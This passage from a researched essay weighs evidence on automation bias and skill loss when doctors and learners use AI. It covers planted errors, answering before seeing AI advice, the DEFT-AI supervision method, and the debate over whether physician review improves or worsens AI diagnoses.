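Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have found that such designs make automation bias worse.

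In a trial with 70 US physicians, answering before seeing the AI's opinion had no clear benefit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave them difficult written cases and an assistant based on GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. But those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. They took about ten and a half minutes per case, and answering first added about a minute. The added time was significant only when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions, which raised it to a minute and a half.

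Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. The trial therefore mostly measures the disadvantage of answering first when the AI is good. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the assistant, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggest that it did not, so its "second opinion" may partly have repeated the physician's answer.

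Answering first also leaves a record of unaided performance. Everett and colleagues used the physicians' first answers, which averaged 75%, as their measure of work without AI. A hospital that kept such answers could notice a decline over the years without switching the AI off.

### Easier checks and better warnings

The cost-benefit account of checking suggests making checks easier instead of demanding more effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Errors should also be easy to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort.

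Another approach is to tell people which outputs most need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. With each case, this group saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average from three other language models. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

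This is good evidence that a warning can help doctors who have already had AI training. But other AI models did part of the checking, and if they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make the doctor less careful. The trial also can't show which cue helped. *When Should Users Check?* had warned that optimistic benchmark scores could cause overtrust, so the benchmark figure may have had no effect or even done some harm.

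### Planted errors

Airports have long used fake threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Threat image projection adds fake threats to the X-ray images of some ordinary bags, typically 1% to 4%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that screeners get a message when they find a fake threat, miss one, or report a threat in a bag without a fake one.

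Planted errors could give reviewers some of the feedback on outcomes that is missing when they work with AI. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI-written summaries to which a supervisor has added 20 known errors. The reviewer finds 12 of the planted errors, or 60%, along with 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally easy to spot, there were about 50, and the reviewer missed about 20. Without the planted errors, the reviewer would know of only 30 errors and would put the AI's error rate at 3% instead of 5%. The planted errors therefore counteract the growing overconfidence in the AI that comes from counting every unnoticed error as a success.

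With only 20 planted errors, though, the estimate is imprecise. The reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, which would mean the reviewer missed about 8 to 48 real errors. A department could get a more precise estimate by combining several months of results, as long as the catch rate stayed fairly steady.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes fake threats that look unrealistic, such as one that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. A mistake a supervisor writes into a chatbot's answer might stand out in the same way. Reviewers would then get good at spotting the supervisor's errors, and their catch rate would overstate how well they spot the chatbot's own.

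It is less clear how much planted errors improve alertness. In the luggage experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed far fewer tools when half of the pictures contained one than when 1% did. Threats are still rare when they are planted in only a few per cent of bags, so most of that improvement may not occur.

Planted errors take time to review, and somebody has to make sure missed ones never reach a patient or customer. So far, researchers have mostly planted errors in AI output to measure how many errors people miss, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Those experiments do not show whether people who receive planted errors for months become better at catching real ones.

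### Scheduled work without AI

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines, but did not legally require them, to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload was low.

The advice to fly by hand on quiet parts of familiar routes may do little for the skills most at risk. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble keeping track of the flight than handling the aircraft, and this kind of flying gives little practice at keeping track. Similarly, AI-free practice for doctors would need to include difficult judgements as well as routine cases.

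The colonoscopy studies offer some evidence on AI-free days, although they were not designed to test them. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some colonoscopies without the software, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. If AI caused that fall, regular work without it does not reliably protect doctors' skills. But neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so the unaided work may have prevented a larger loss.

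Working without AI also means losing its benefits. If a hospital switched off computer-aided detection (CADe) for one colonoscopy in ten, the pooled trials suggest that doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 1,000. About one of those patients would have an advanced adenoma or cancer. Doctors could avoid these extra misses by practising on recorded cases instead. For scans and slides, they could also give their own reading before seeing the AI's, which gives them unaided practice while the patient still benefits from the AI.

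*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Reviewing tools beforehand can keep out bad ones but doesn't show whether doctors will keep their skills after years of using a good one.

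Hospitals also have to decide which skills are worth practicing. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, was still asking this in November. He also said that when the AI is unavailable, "everybody is uncomfortable".

### Supervising a trainee who uses AI

The 2025 review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin that warned of never-skilling also proposed a way for supervisors to respond when a trainee has used AI. It is called DEFT-AI, after its five parts: diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* gives examples of the questions a supervisor might ask. If a trainee had consulted a chatbot about a patient with chest pain, the conversation could go like this:

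1. **Diagnosis.** The trainee proposes a diagnosis and explains the reasoning behind it. The supervisor asks what prompts the trainee used and how the AI's answer changed their approach.
2. **Evidence.** The supervisor asks what supports the diagnosis and how the trainee verified the AI's answer.
3. **Feedback.** They discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the trainee's reasoning and use of the AI.
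4. **Teaching.** The supervisor fills the gaps, for example by showing the trainee how to appraise a source or write a better prompt.
5. **Recommendation.** They agree on how the trainee should use AI in similar cases.

For the last step, the review describes two ways of working. In "centaur" mode, the clinician gives the AI low-risk, well-defined tasks, such as summarising data, and keeps control of the important judgements. The review recommends centaur mode for complex or uncertain cases. In "cyborg" mode, the clinician and the AI work out the answer together. Cyborg mode is efficient for routine tasks but carries a higher risk of automation bias.

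DEFT-AI makes trainees do some of the reasoning they might otherwise leave to the AI, which fits the theory that effortful practice produces lasting skill. The review drew on more than 70 earlier publications, but it did not test whether trainees supervised this way make better diagnoses on their own. The method also takes supervisors' time, and some supervisors know less about AI than their trainees do.

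The review suggests asking the AI to explain its reasoning step by step so that clinicians can evaluate the logic. This could mislead trainees, because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer, as Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. A trainee can judge whether the argument is sound, but cannot assume that the AI reached its diagnosis that way.

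### The endoscopy curriculum and when to introduce AI

In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues present six statements from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy on using AI safely. The society recommends that doctors have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy, understand how AI works and get practical training with approved systems. They should also know about the biases that affect people who work with AI, and should not rely on it exclusively. Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after they introduce AI.

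The society invited 25 task force members, three engineering advisers and 65 other members to vote. Every statement reached the required 80% agreement in the first round. But the task force had too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally, so the statements rest on expert opinion.

The advice to monitor ADR could be the most useful in practice, but only if hospitals also measure ADR with the AI switched off, because that would show a decline in the doctors' own ability.

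Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on whether trainees should learn the basics before they use AI, because there is too little evidence. The requirement for basic competence seems to favour a delay, but they acknowledge that no evidence directly supports it. The small Polish study of trainees offers some evidence against a delay, since the doctors who trained with CADe later found more adenomas without it, but six doctors are too few to settle the question.

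Mori and colleagues suggest making false alarms less prominent to reduce automation bias, whereas Orzeszko and colleagues think false alarms helped their trainees by giving them more to check. Both could be right if false alarms teach beginners but only distract experienced doctors.

### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

An editorial described in BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking* (2025) proposes that trainees practise checking on cases that mix correct and deliberately flawed AI answers. They would accept, amend or reject each answer and justify their decision from primary sources. The editorial also recommends supervised exams without AI, and grading how students reached an answer as well as the answer itself.

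Exams without AI can't replace these exercises, because a student who does well alone may still defer to a wrong answer from the AI. The exercises also need to include correct AI answers, or a student who learned to reject everything would get full marks.

Teaching of this kind is at an early stage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. Teaching alone is probably not enough, because physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed.

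### Showing learners how they use AI

AI can also avoid harming learners by withholding answers, as the guided tutor in the Turkish school trial did, but learners may not tolerate this. Richardson and colleagues cite a small study in which learners whose chatbot answered every question did better on an immediate test than those whose chatbot asked guiding questions, because most of the second group lost interest.

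In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested giving learners feedback on how they used an AI assistant while keeping full answers available. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems online and then did six more without AI. The assistant gave hints by default and a full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to pay attention to next. Some earned ten points for a correct answer with only hints or no AI, and one point if they had asked for the full answer.

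| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Does not apply | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer. It also raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%, a gain of about five or six percentage points in scores. Both results are borderline because they were significant only in one-sided tests, which Maier and colleagues had planned in advance.

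The feedback may have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. People who received it were about as likely as the AI-only group to ask for at least one full answer. But after asking for one, they asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback. People who received feedback did not get better at predicting their own test scores, so it seems to have changed their behavior more than their knowledge of their ability.

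The points had no significant effect on either outcome, but they made people use the assistant less overall, including for help that might have been useful. They had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might have had a different effect.

People who received feedback did about as well as those who had never had AI, so using AI with feedback did not improve learning over using no AI. The AI-only group did not score significantly lower than the group without AI, so there was also little harm for feedback to prevent. One reason may be that people had to ask for a full answer, which fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of chatbot users mainly took answers from the chatbot. Setting an assistant to give hints first may therefore protect learners even without feedback, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

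### Once the novelty wears off

Buçinca and colleagues, Everett and colleagues, and Maier and colleagues each tested people in a single session, so their trials can't show whether the effects last. The effects may fade with repetition. Approval prompts in Claude Code were also meant to make people check, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. Similarly, a doctor who has to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's might eventually type the first thing that comes to mind.

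Guided tutors have had longer trials, but the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee did not test whether the benefits lasted after students stopped using the tutor. Threat image projection, which shows airport screeners fake threats, has been in use for more than twenty years, so airports can evidently keep it running. To find out whether it keeps screeners alert, researchers would need to compare them with screeners who see no fake threats.

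Employers could use the records that some of these measures produce to look for signs that doctors' skill or effort is fading. If the answers doctors give before using AI get worse over several months while their answers with AI stay good, they may have lost skill or stopped taking the first answer seriously. A short test without AI, with a result that matters to the doctors, would help show which.

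## The dispute over whether the loss matters

Every way of protecting people's skills takes time, costs money or sacrifices some of the AI's benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the skills still matter. Some doctors and investors think many of these skills soon won't matter, or even that a doctor who keeps checking the AI will make care worse. Others think the ability to work without AI will matter most when AI does nearly all the work.

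### Skills that people could afford to lose

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the US, told Tanner he used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if an operation went wrong. But 15 or 20 years later, he said, they don't need to, because improved technology lets surgeons deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

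This is one surgeon's recollection, with no figures on how patients fared in the years between. The old skill also became dispensable because the new method became able to handle its own failures. Checking AI output would become dispensable in the same way if other software reliably caught the AI's errors. The traffic-light warnings that helped physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues are an early version of this, but they came from models that may share some of ChatGPT's blind spots.

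Calculators are a better-documented precedent. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes fears in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' basic mathematics. The fears proved unfounded because schools kept teaching the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills.

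Ong and colleagues report concerns that the analogy with calculators is imperfect, because AI is moving into judgement, interpretation and communication, which are central to a doctor's expertise. Calculators also differ from AI because they almost never get a sum wrong, so pupils only have to notice when they have pressed the wrong key. An AI's errors can be much more convincing. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations led medical students astray, and these students tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Even correct explanations didn't improve students' accuracy.

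Ong and colleagues pair this with a survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision during a year of hospital placements. Those who engaged with it more later reported understanding AI better, and students who reported better understanding tended to score higher on critical thinking. The students rated themselves, so this is weak evidence of skill, but it fits the history of calculators, which schools adapted to by continuing to teach arithmetic. That history supports using a new tool while deliberately keeping the old skill, but it offers little evidence about what happens if nobody teaches the skill.

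### When the person makes the result worse

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the journal JAMA. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they expect it to also outperform doctors who check its work. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives their two reasons: experts tend to distrust algorithms and overrule good advice, and relying on AI erodes the experts' own skill. Deskilling is therefore part of their case for removing the doctor's check.

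The argument has a simple arithmetical basis. A reviewer improves on the AI only when

AI error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − AI error rate) × share of right answers spoiled

The earlier formula for errors that get through left out cases where a checker changes a correct AI answer to a wrong one. These cases matter more as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

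*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate both sides. Thirteen clinicians in Seoul diagnosed 100 ear images without AI, then again three months later with an AI's answers. The AI alone got 95 right.

| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | AI's errors corrected | AI's right answers spoiled | Review helps if the AI errs more than |
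|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 11 of 15 | 27 of 285 | 11% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 14 of 25 | 20 of 475 | 7% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 8 of 25 | 50 of 475 | 25% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published counts. They could be slightly off because the counts of corrections cover only images on which the clinician initially disagreed with the AI.

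All three groups did much better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, so these clinicians would have done better on these images by checking less. A junior resident who accepted every AI answer would have scored 95% instead of about 87%.

But the AI got only five images wrong, so the correction rates depend on very few cases. The study design also favoured the AI. The same two specialists labelled the training images and the test images, so the AI was scored against the judgments it had been trained to reproduce. Yi and colleagues also dropped every image on which the two specialists disagreed, so they did not test the AI on the ambiguous ears where a professor's opinion might be most useful.

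Larger collections of studies show the same pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments involving generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.35. That standard is demanding because nobody knows beforehand which partner will do better, and choosing the better one afterwards slightly inflates its score. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, found that the combination did better than the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, and worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

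Recent trials with physicians are less clear. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone, at 87% (their abstract gives 90%), and physicians who used it, at 85% and 82%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference, but its confidence interval ran from less than half to more than three times the odds of a correct diagnosis. Neither result shows that physicians worsen the AI's performance or improve on it.

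### Where overruling the AI helps

Doctors sometimes overrule correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of decisions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, in which AI did not help on average because the radiologists gave it too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

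Clinicians also follow bad advice from AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time with an inaccurate AI. When the system withheld its low-confidence outputs, their accuracy rose to 55%, but their rate of missed cases remained higher than when they worked alone.

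A person seems to add most when they know something that the AI doesn't. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 real online visits for minor complaints. Reviewers preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%, and rated them equal in the rest. The AI was better at spotting red flags and following guidelines, while the physicians were better at adapting when new information came up during the consultation. Replacing the AI's recommendation with the physician's in only that 11.3% of visits would have produced better recommendations overall than the AI alone.

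In a reply printed in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler cite these visits as evidence against keeping a doctor in the loop, since the physicians had access to the AI's advice and still did worse. But the physicians had to scroll down to see that advice, and nobody knows how many did. The study therefore compares AI with physicians and provides little evidence about physicians who check AI. The reviewers also knew which recommendations were the AI's, and the company that made the system paid for the study.

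Human revision clearly helped in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, which concerned end-of-life care. Health professionals rated the texts' medical validity. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by physicians scored four or more, compared with 65% of physicians' own texts and 53% of unrevised AI drafts. Editing may have helped because such explanations have no single right answer that a reviser could replace with a wrong one.

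### Better scores and better care

Robert Wachter, the physician whose book the JAMA essay disputes, agrees that when AI is given a tidy set of facts, it will often do better than doctors, and doctors may get in the way. But he objects that the essay neglects what physicians bring besides diagnosis and choice of treatment, and he argues that patients will continue to value these other contributions. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said more bluntly in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop."

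Ranji raises a more testable objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the evidence measures steps such as choosing a test, often with simulated patients, and medicine has often improved a measurable step without making patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Because that trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, its result should concern those who favour AI-assisted doctors as much as those who favour AI alone.

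The essay's evidence is uneven. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay treats radiology as an exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. It also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used old versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have also replaced several that the essay relies on, though this probably means its figures understate what AI can do now. One of its authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

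Emanuel answers such criticism in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026) by saying that the forecast concerns AI four years from now. That is fair, but a hospital can't use a forecast about 2030 to choose which doctors to remove from decisions today.

### Whether catching errors is a skill of its own

People who want to preserve unaided skill usually assume that a person needs it to notice when the AI is wrong. If catching errors required only a narrower skill, hospitals could teach that skill directly and stop trying to preserve much of the rest.

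Some checks need less skill than the task. A person can look up a cited guideline without being able to write one, or run a program's tests without being able to write the program. But a doctor has no similarly easy way to check an AI's label of a mole as benign. To doubt the label, the doctor has to notice something suspicious in the mole.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make a similar point about laboratories. Someone with long practice notices when a curve has an odd shape or the data are suspiciously tidy, without being able to explain how. If that is right, a lecture on AI errors won't teach the skill. But a trainee might learn it without years at the bench, by judging thousands of good and bad curves and finding out each time whether they were right.

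The ear study is a rough test. The professors corrected 73% of the AI's errors and the junior residents 32%, so the better diagnosticians caught more errors. The senior residents did much worse than the professors without the AI but got the best results with it, because they changed fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones. Knowing when to leave the AI's answer alone may therefore depend less on diagnostic skill than catching its errors does, but the AI got only five images wrong, so this is weak evidence at most.

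Skill at the task isn't enough either. In the conversation experiments, many students who had felt 95% sure of a correct answer gave it up after an AI argued against it. Margondai and colleagues want schools to teach "verification competence", the ability to evaluate output, with timed practice, known answers and feedback. But they expect it to fade without practice, like any other skill, so people taught it separately would still need to keep practising.

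Noticing an error is also different from knowing what to do instead. Airline pilots nearly always noticed that an instrument had failed, but often could not work out the right response. A doctor trained only to spot bad output could reject an AI's treatment plan and then have no alternative to offer. That might be acceptable if a fully skilled colleague were available, in which case a hospital would need only some of its doctors to be fully skilled.

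Researchers could test how far the skill of checking AI answers depends on being able to do the task. They could have half of a group of beginners practice the task and the other half spend the same number of hours practicing judging AI answers, then test everyone on outputs with planted errors. If the second half caught as many errors as the first, the main reason to preserve the full skill would be work done without AI.

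### When the AI is absent or silent

People usually defend unaided skill by pointing to outages, but none of the participants in this dispute says how often outages happen. A better-documented reason is that some systems are designed to leave some cases to clinicians. In the online clinic that Zeltzer and colleagues studied, the AI withheld its usual recommendations in 133 of 639 visits with complete records (21%) because it could not determine how urgent the case was. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* stresses that this happened even though the study covered only simple complaints.

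Rajpurkar proposes to make this division of labour the rule, with AI reading the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians handling the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI split the work, although they warn that their comparison doesn't prove the split was the cause. Such a system avoids most of the spoiled answers. But it also leaves doctors with the hardest cases and takes away the easy ones they used to practise on, the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants.

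Someone who once had the skill may be able to recover it, as the accountants began to do after losing their software. A doctor who never learned to diagnose without AI would have to learn from scratch, probably with fewer colleagues able to teach. Chehade's surgeons avoided this problem because their old skill was needed less. The 21% rate of withheld advice suggests that the need for unaided judgement in medicine hasn't fallen that far yet.

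### Whether the evidence is too thin to act on

Much of the case for waiting appears in Margondai and colleagues, who describe the field evidence that AI erodes skill as one contested study of colonoscopy, a pattern from aviation and some small or correlational findings. They contrast this with the calculator research and a meta-analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. They could have made the case stronger by discussing the colonoscopy studies from Japan and Norway that found no significant loss.

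But the evidence from past technologies is weaker than it looks. People whose memory is failing may stop using computers, which would make technology look protective even if it did nothing. Dementia in old age is also very different from a radiologist losing the ability to read scans. And Margondai and colleagues themselves cite a contrary study, in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and lost more of it over three years.

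They think the evidence "does not support panic or reassurance", but they still recommend regular unassisted practice, planted errors and deliberate training for juniors whose routine work AI has taken over.

Limited evidence is a better argument against measures with large downsides than against those with small ones. Switching off a useful AI one day in ten harms some patients for an uncertain benefit. Measuring how well doctors work before the AI is introduced costs little, and nobody can do it afterwards. The argument that a lost skill may be hard to rebuild also has limits, because on its own it would justify preserving every skill, even obsolete ones such as using a slide rule.

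### The facts on which the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI error rates will fall. At the senior residents' rates, review helps if the AI errs more than 7% of the time and does harm below that. Someone who expects an error rate of 2% within a few years and someone who expects 10% can agree on this calculation but want opposite policies. Both could be right in the same hospital, since the JAMA essay acknowledges studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

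The value of review also depends on whether the remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose a reviewer spoils 4% of right answers. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer corrects 60 answers and spoils 36. If the AI improves to 20 errors, the reviewer spoils about 39 answers and corrects 12 at the same catch rate, or only two if the catch rate falls to 10%. Review now spoils more answers than it corrects in both cases. But if a missed error does ten times as much damage as a spoiled answer, review is still worthwhile at the 60% catch rate, though not at 10%. So when errors are rare but serious, whether review is worthwhile depends on the reviewer's skill.

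How often people must work without AI is the easiest of these questions to answer. A hospital could log every case in which its AI was down, withheld its advice or lacked information that the doctor had, and record how the patient fared. If such cases were rare and mild, Chehade's optimism would look reasonable for that kind of work. But if they made up a fifth of all cases, as in the online clinic, the hospital would still need doctors who can manage without the AI.
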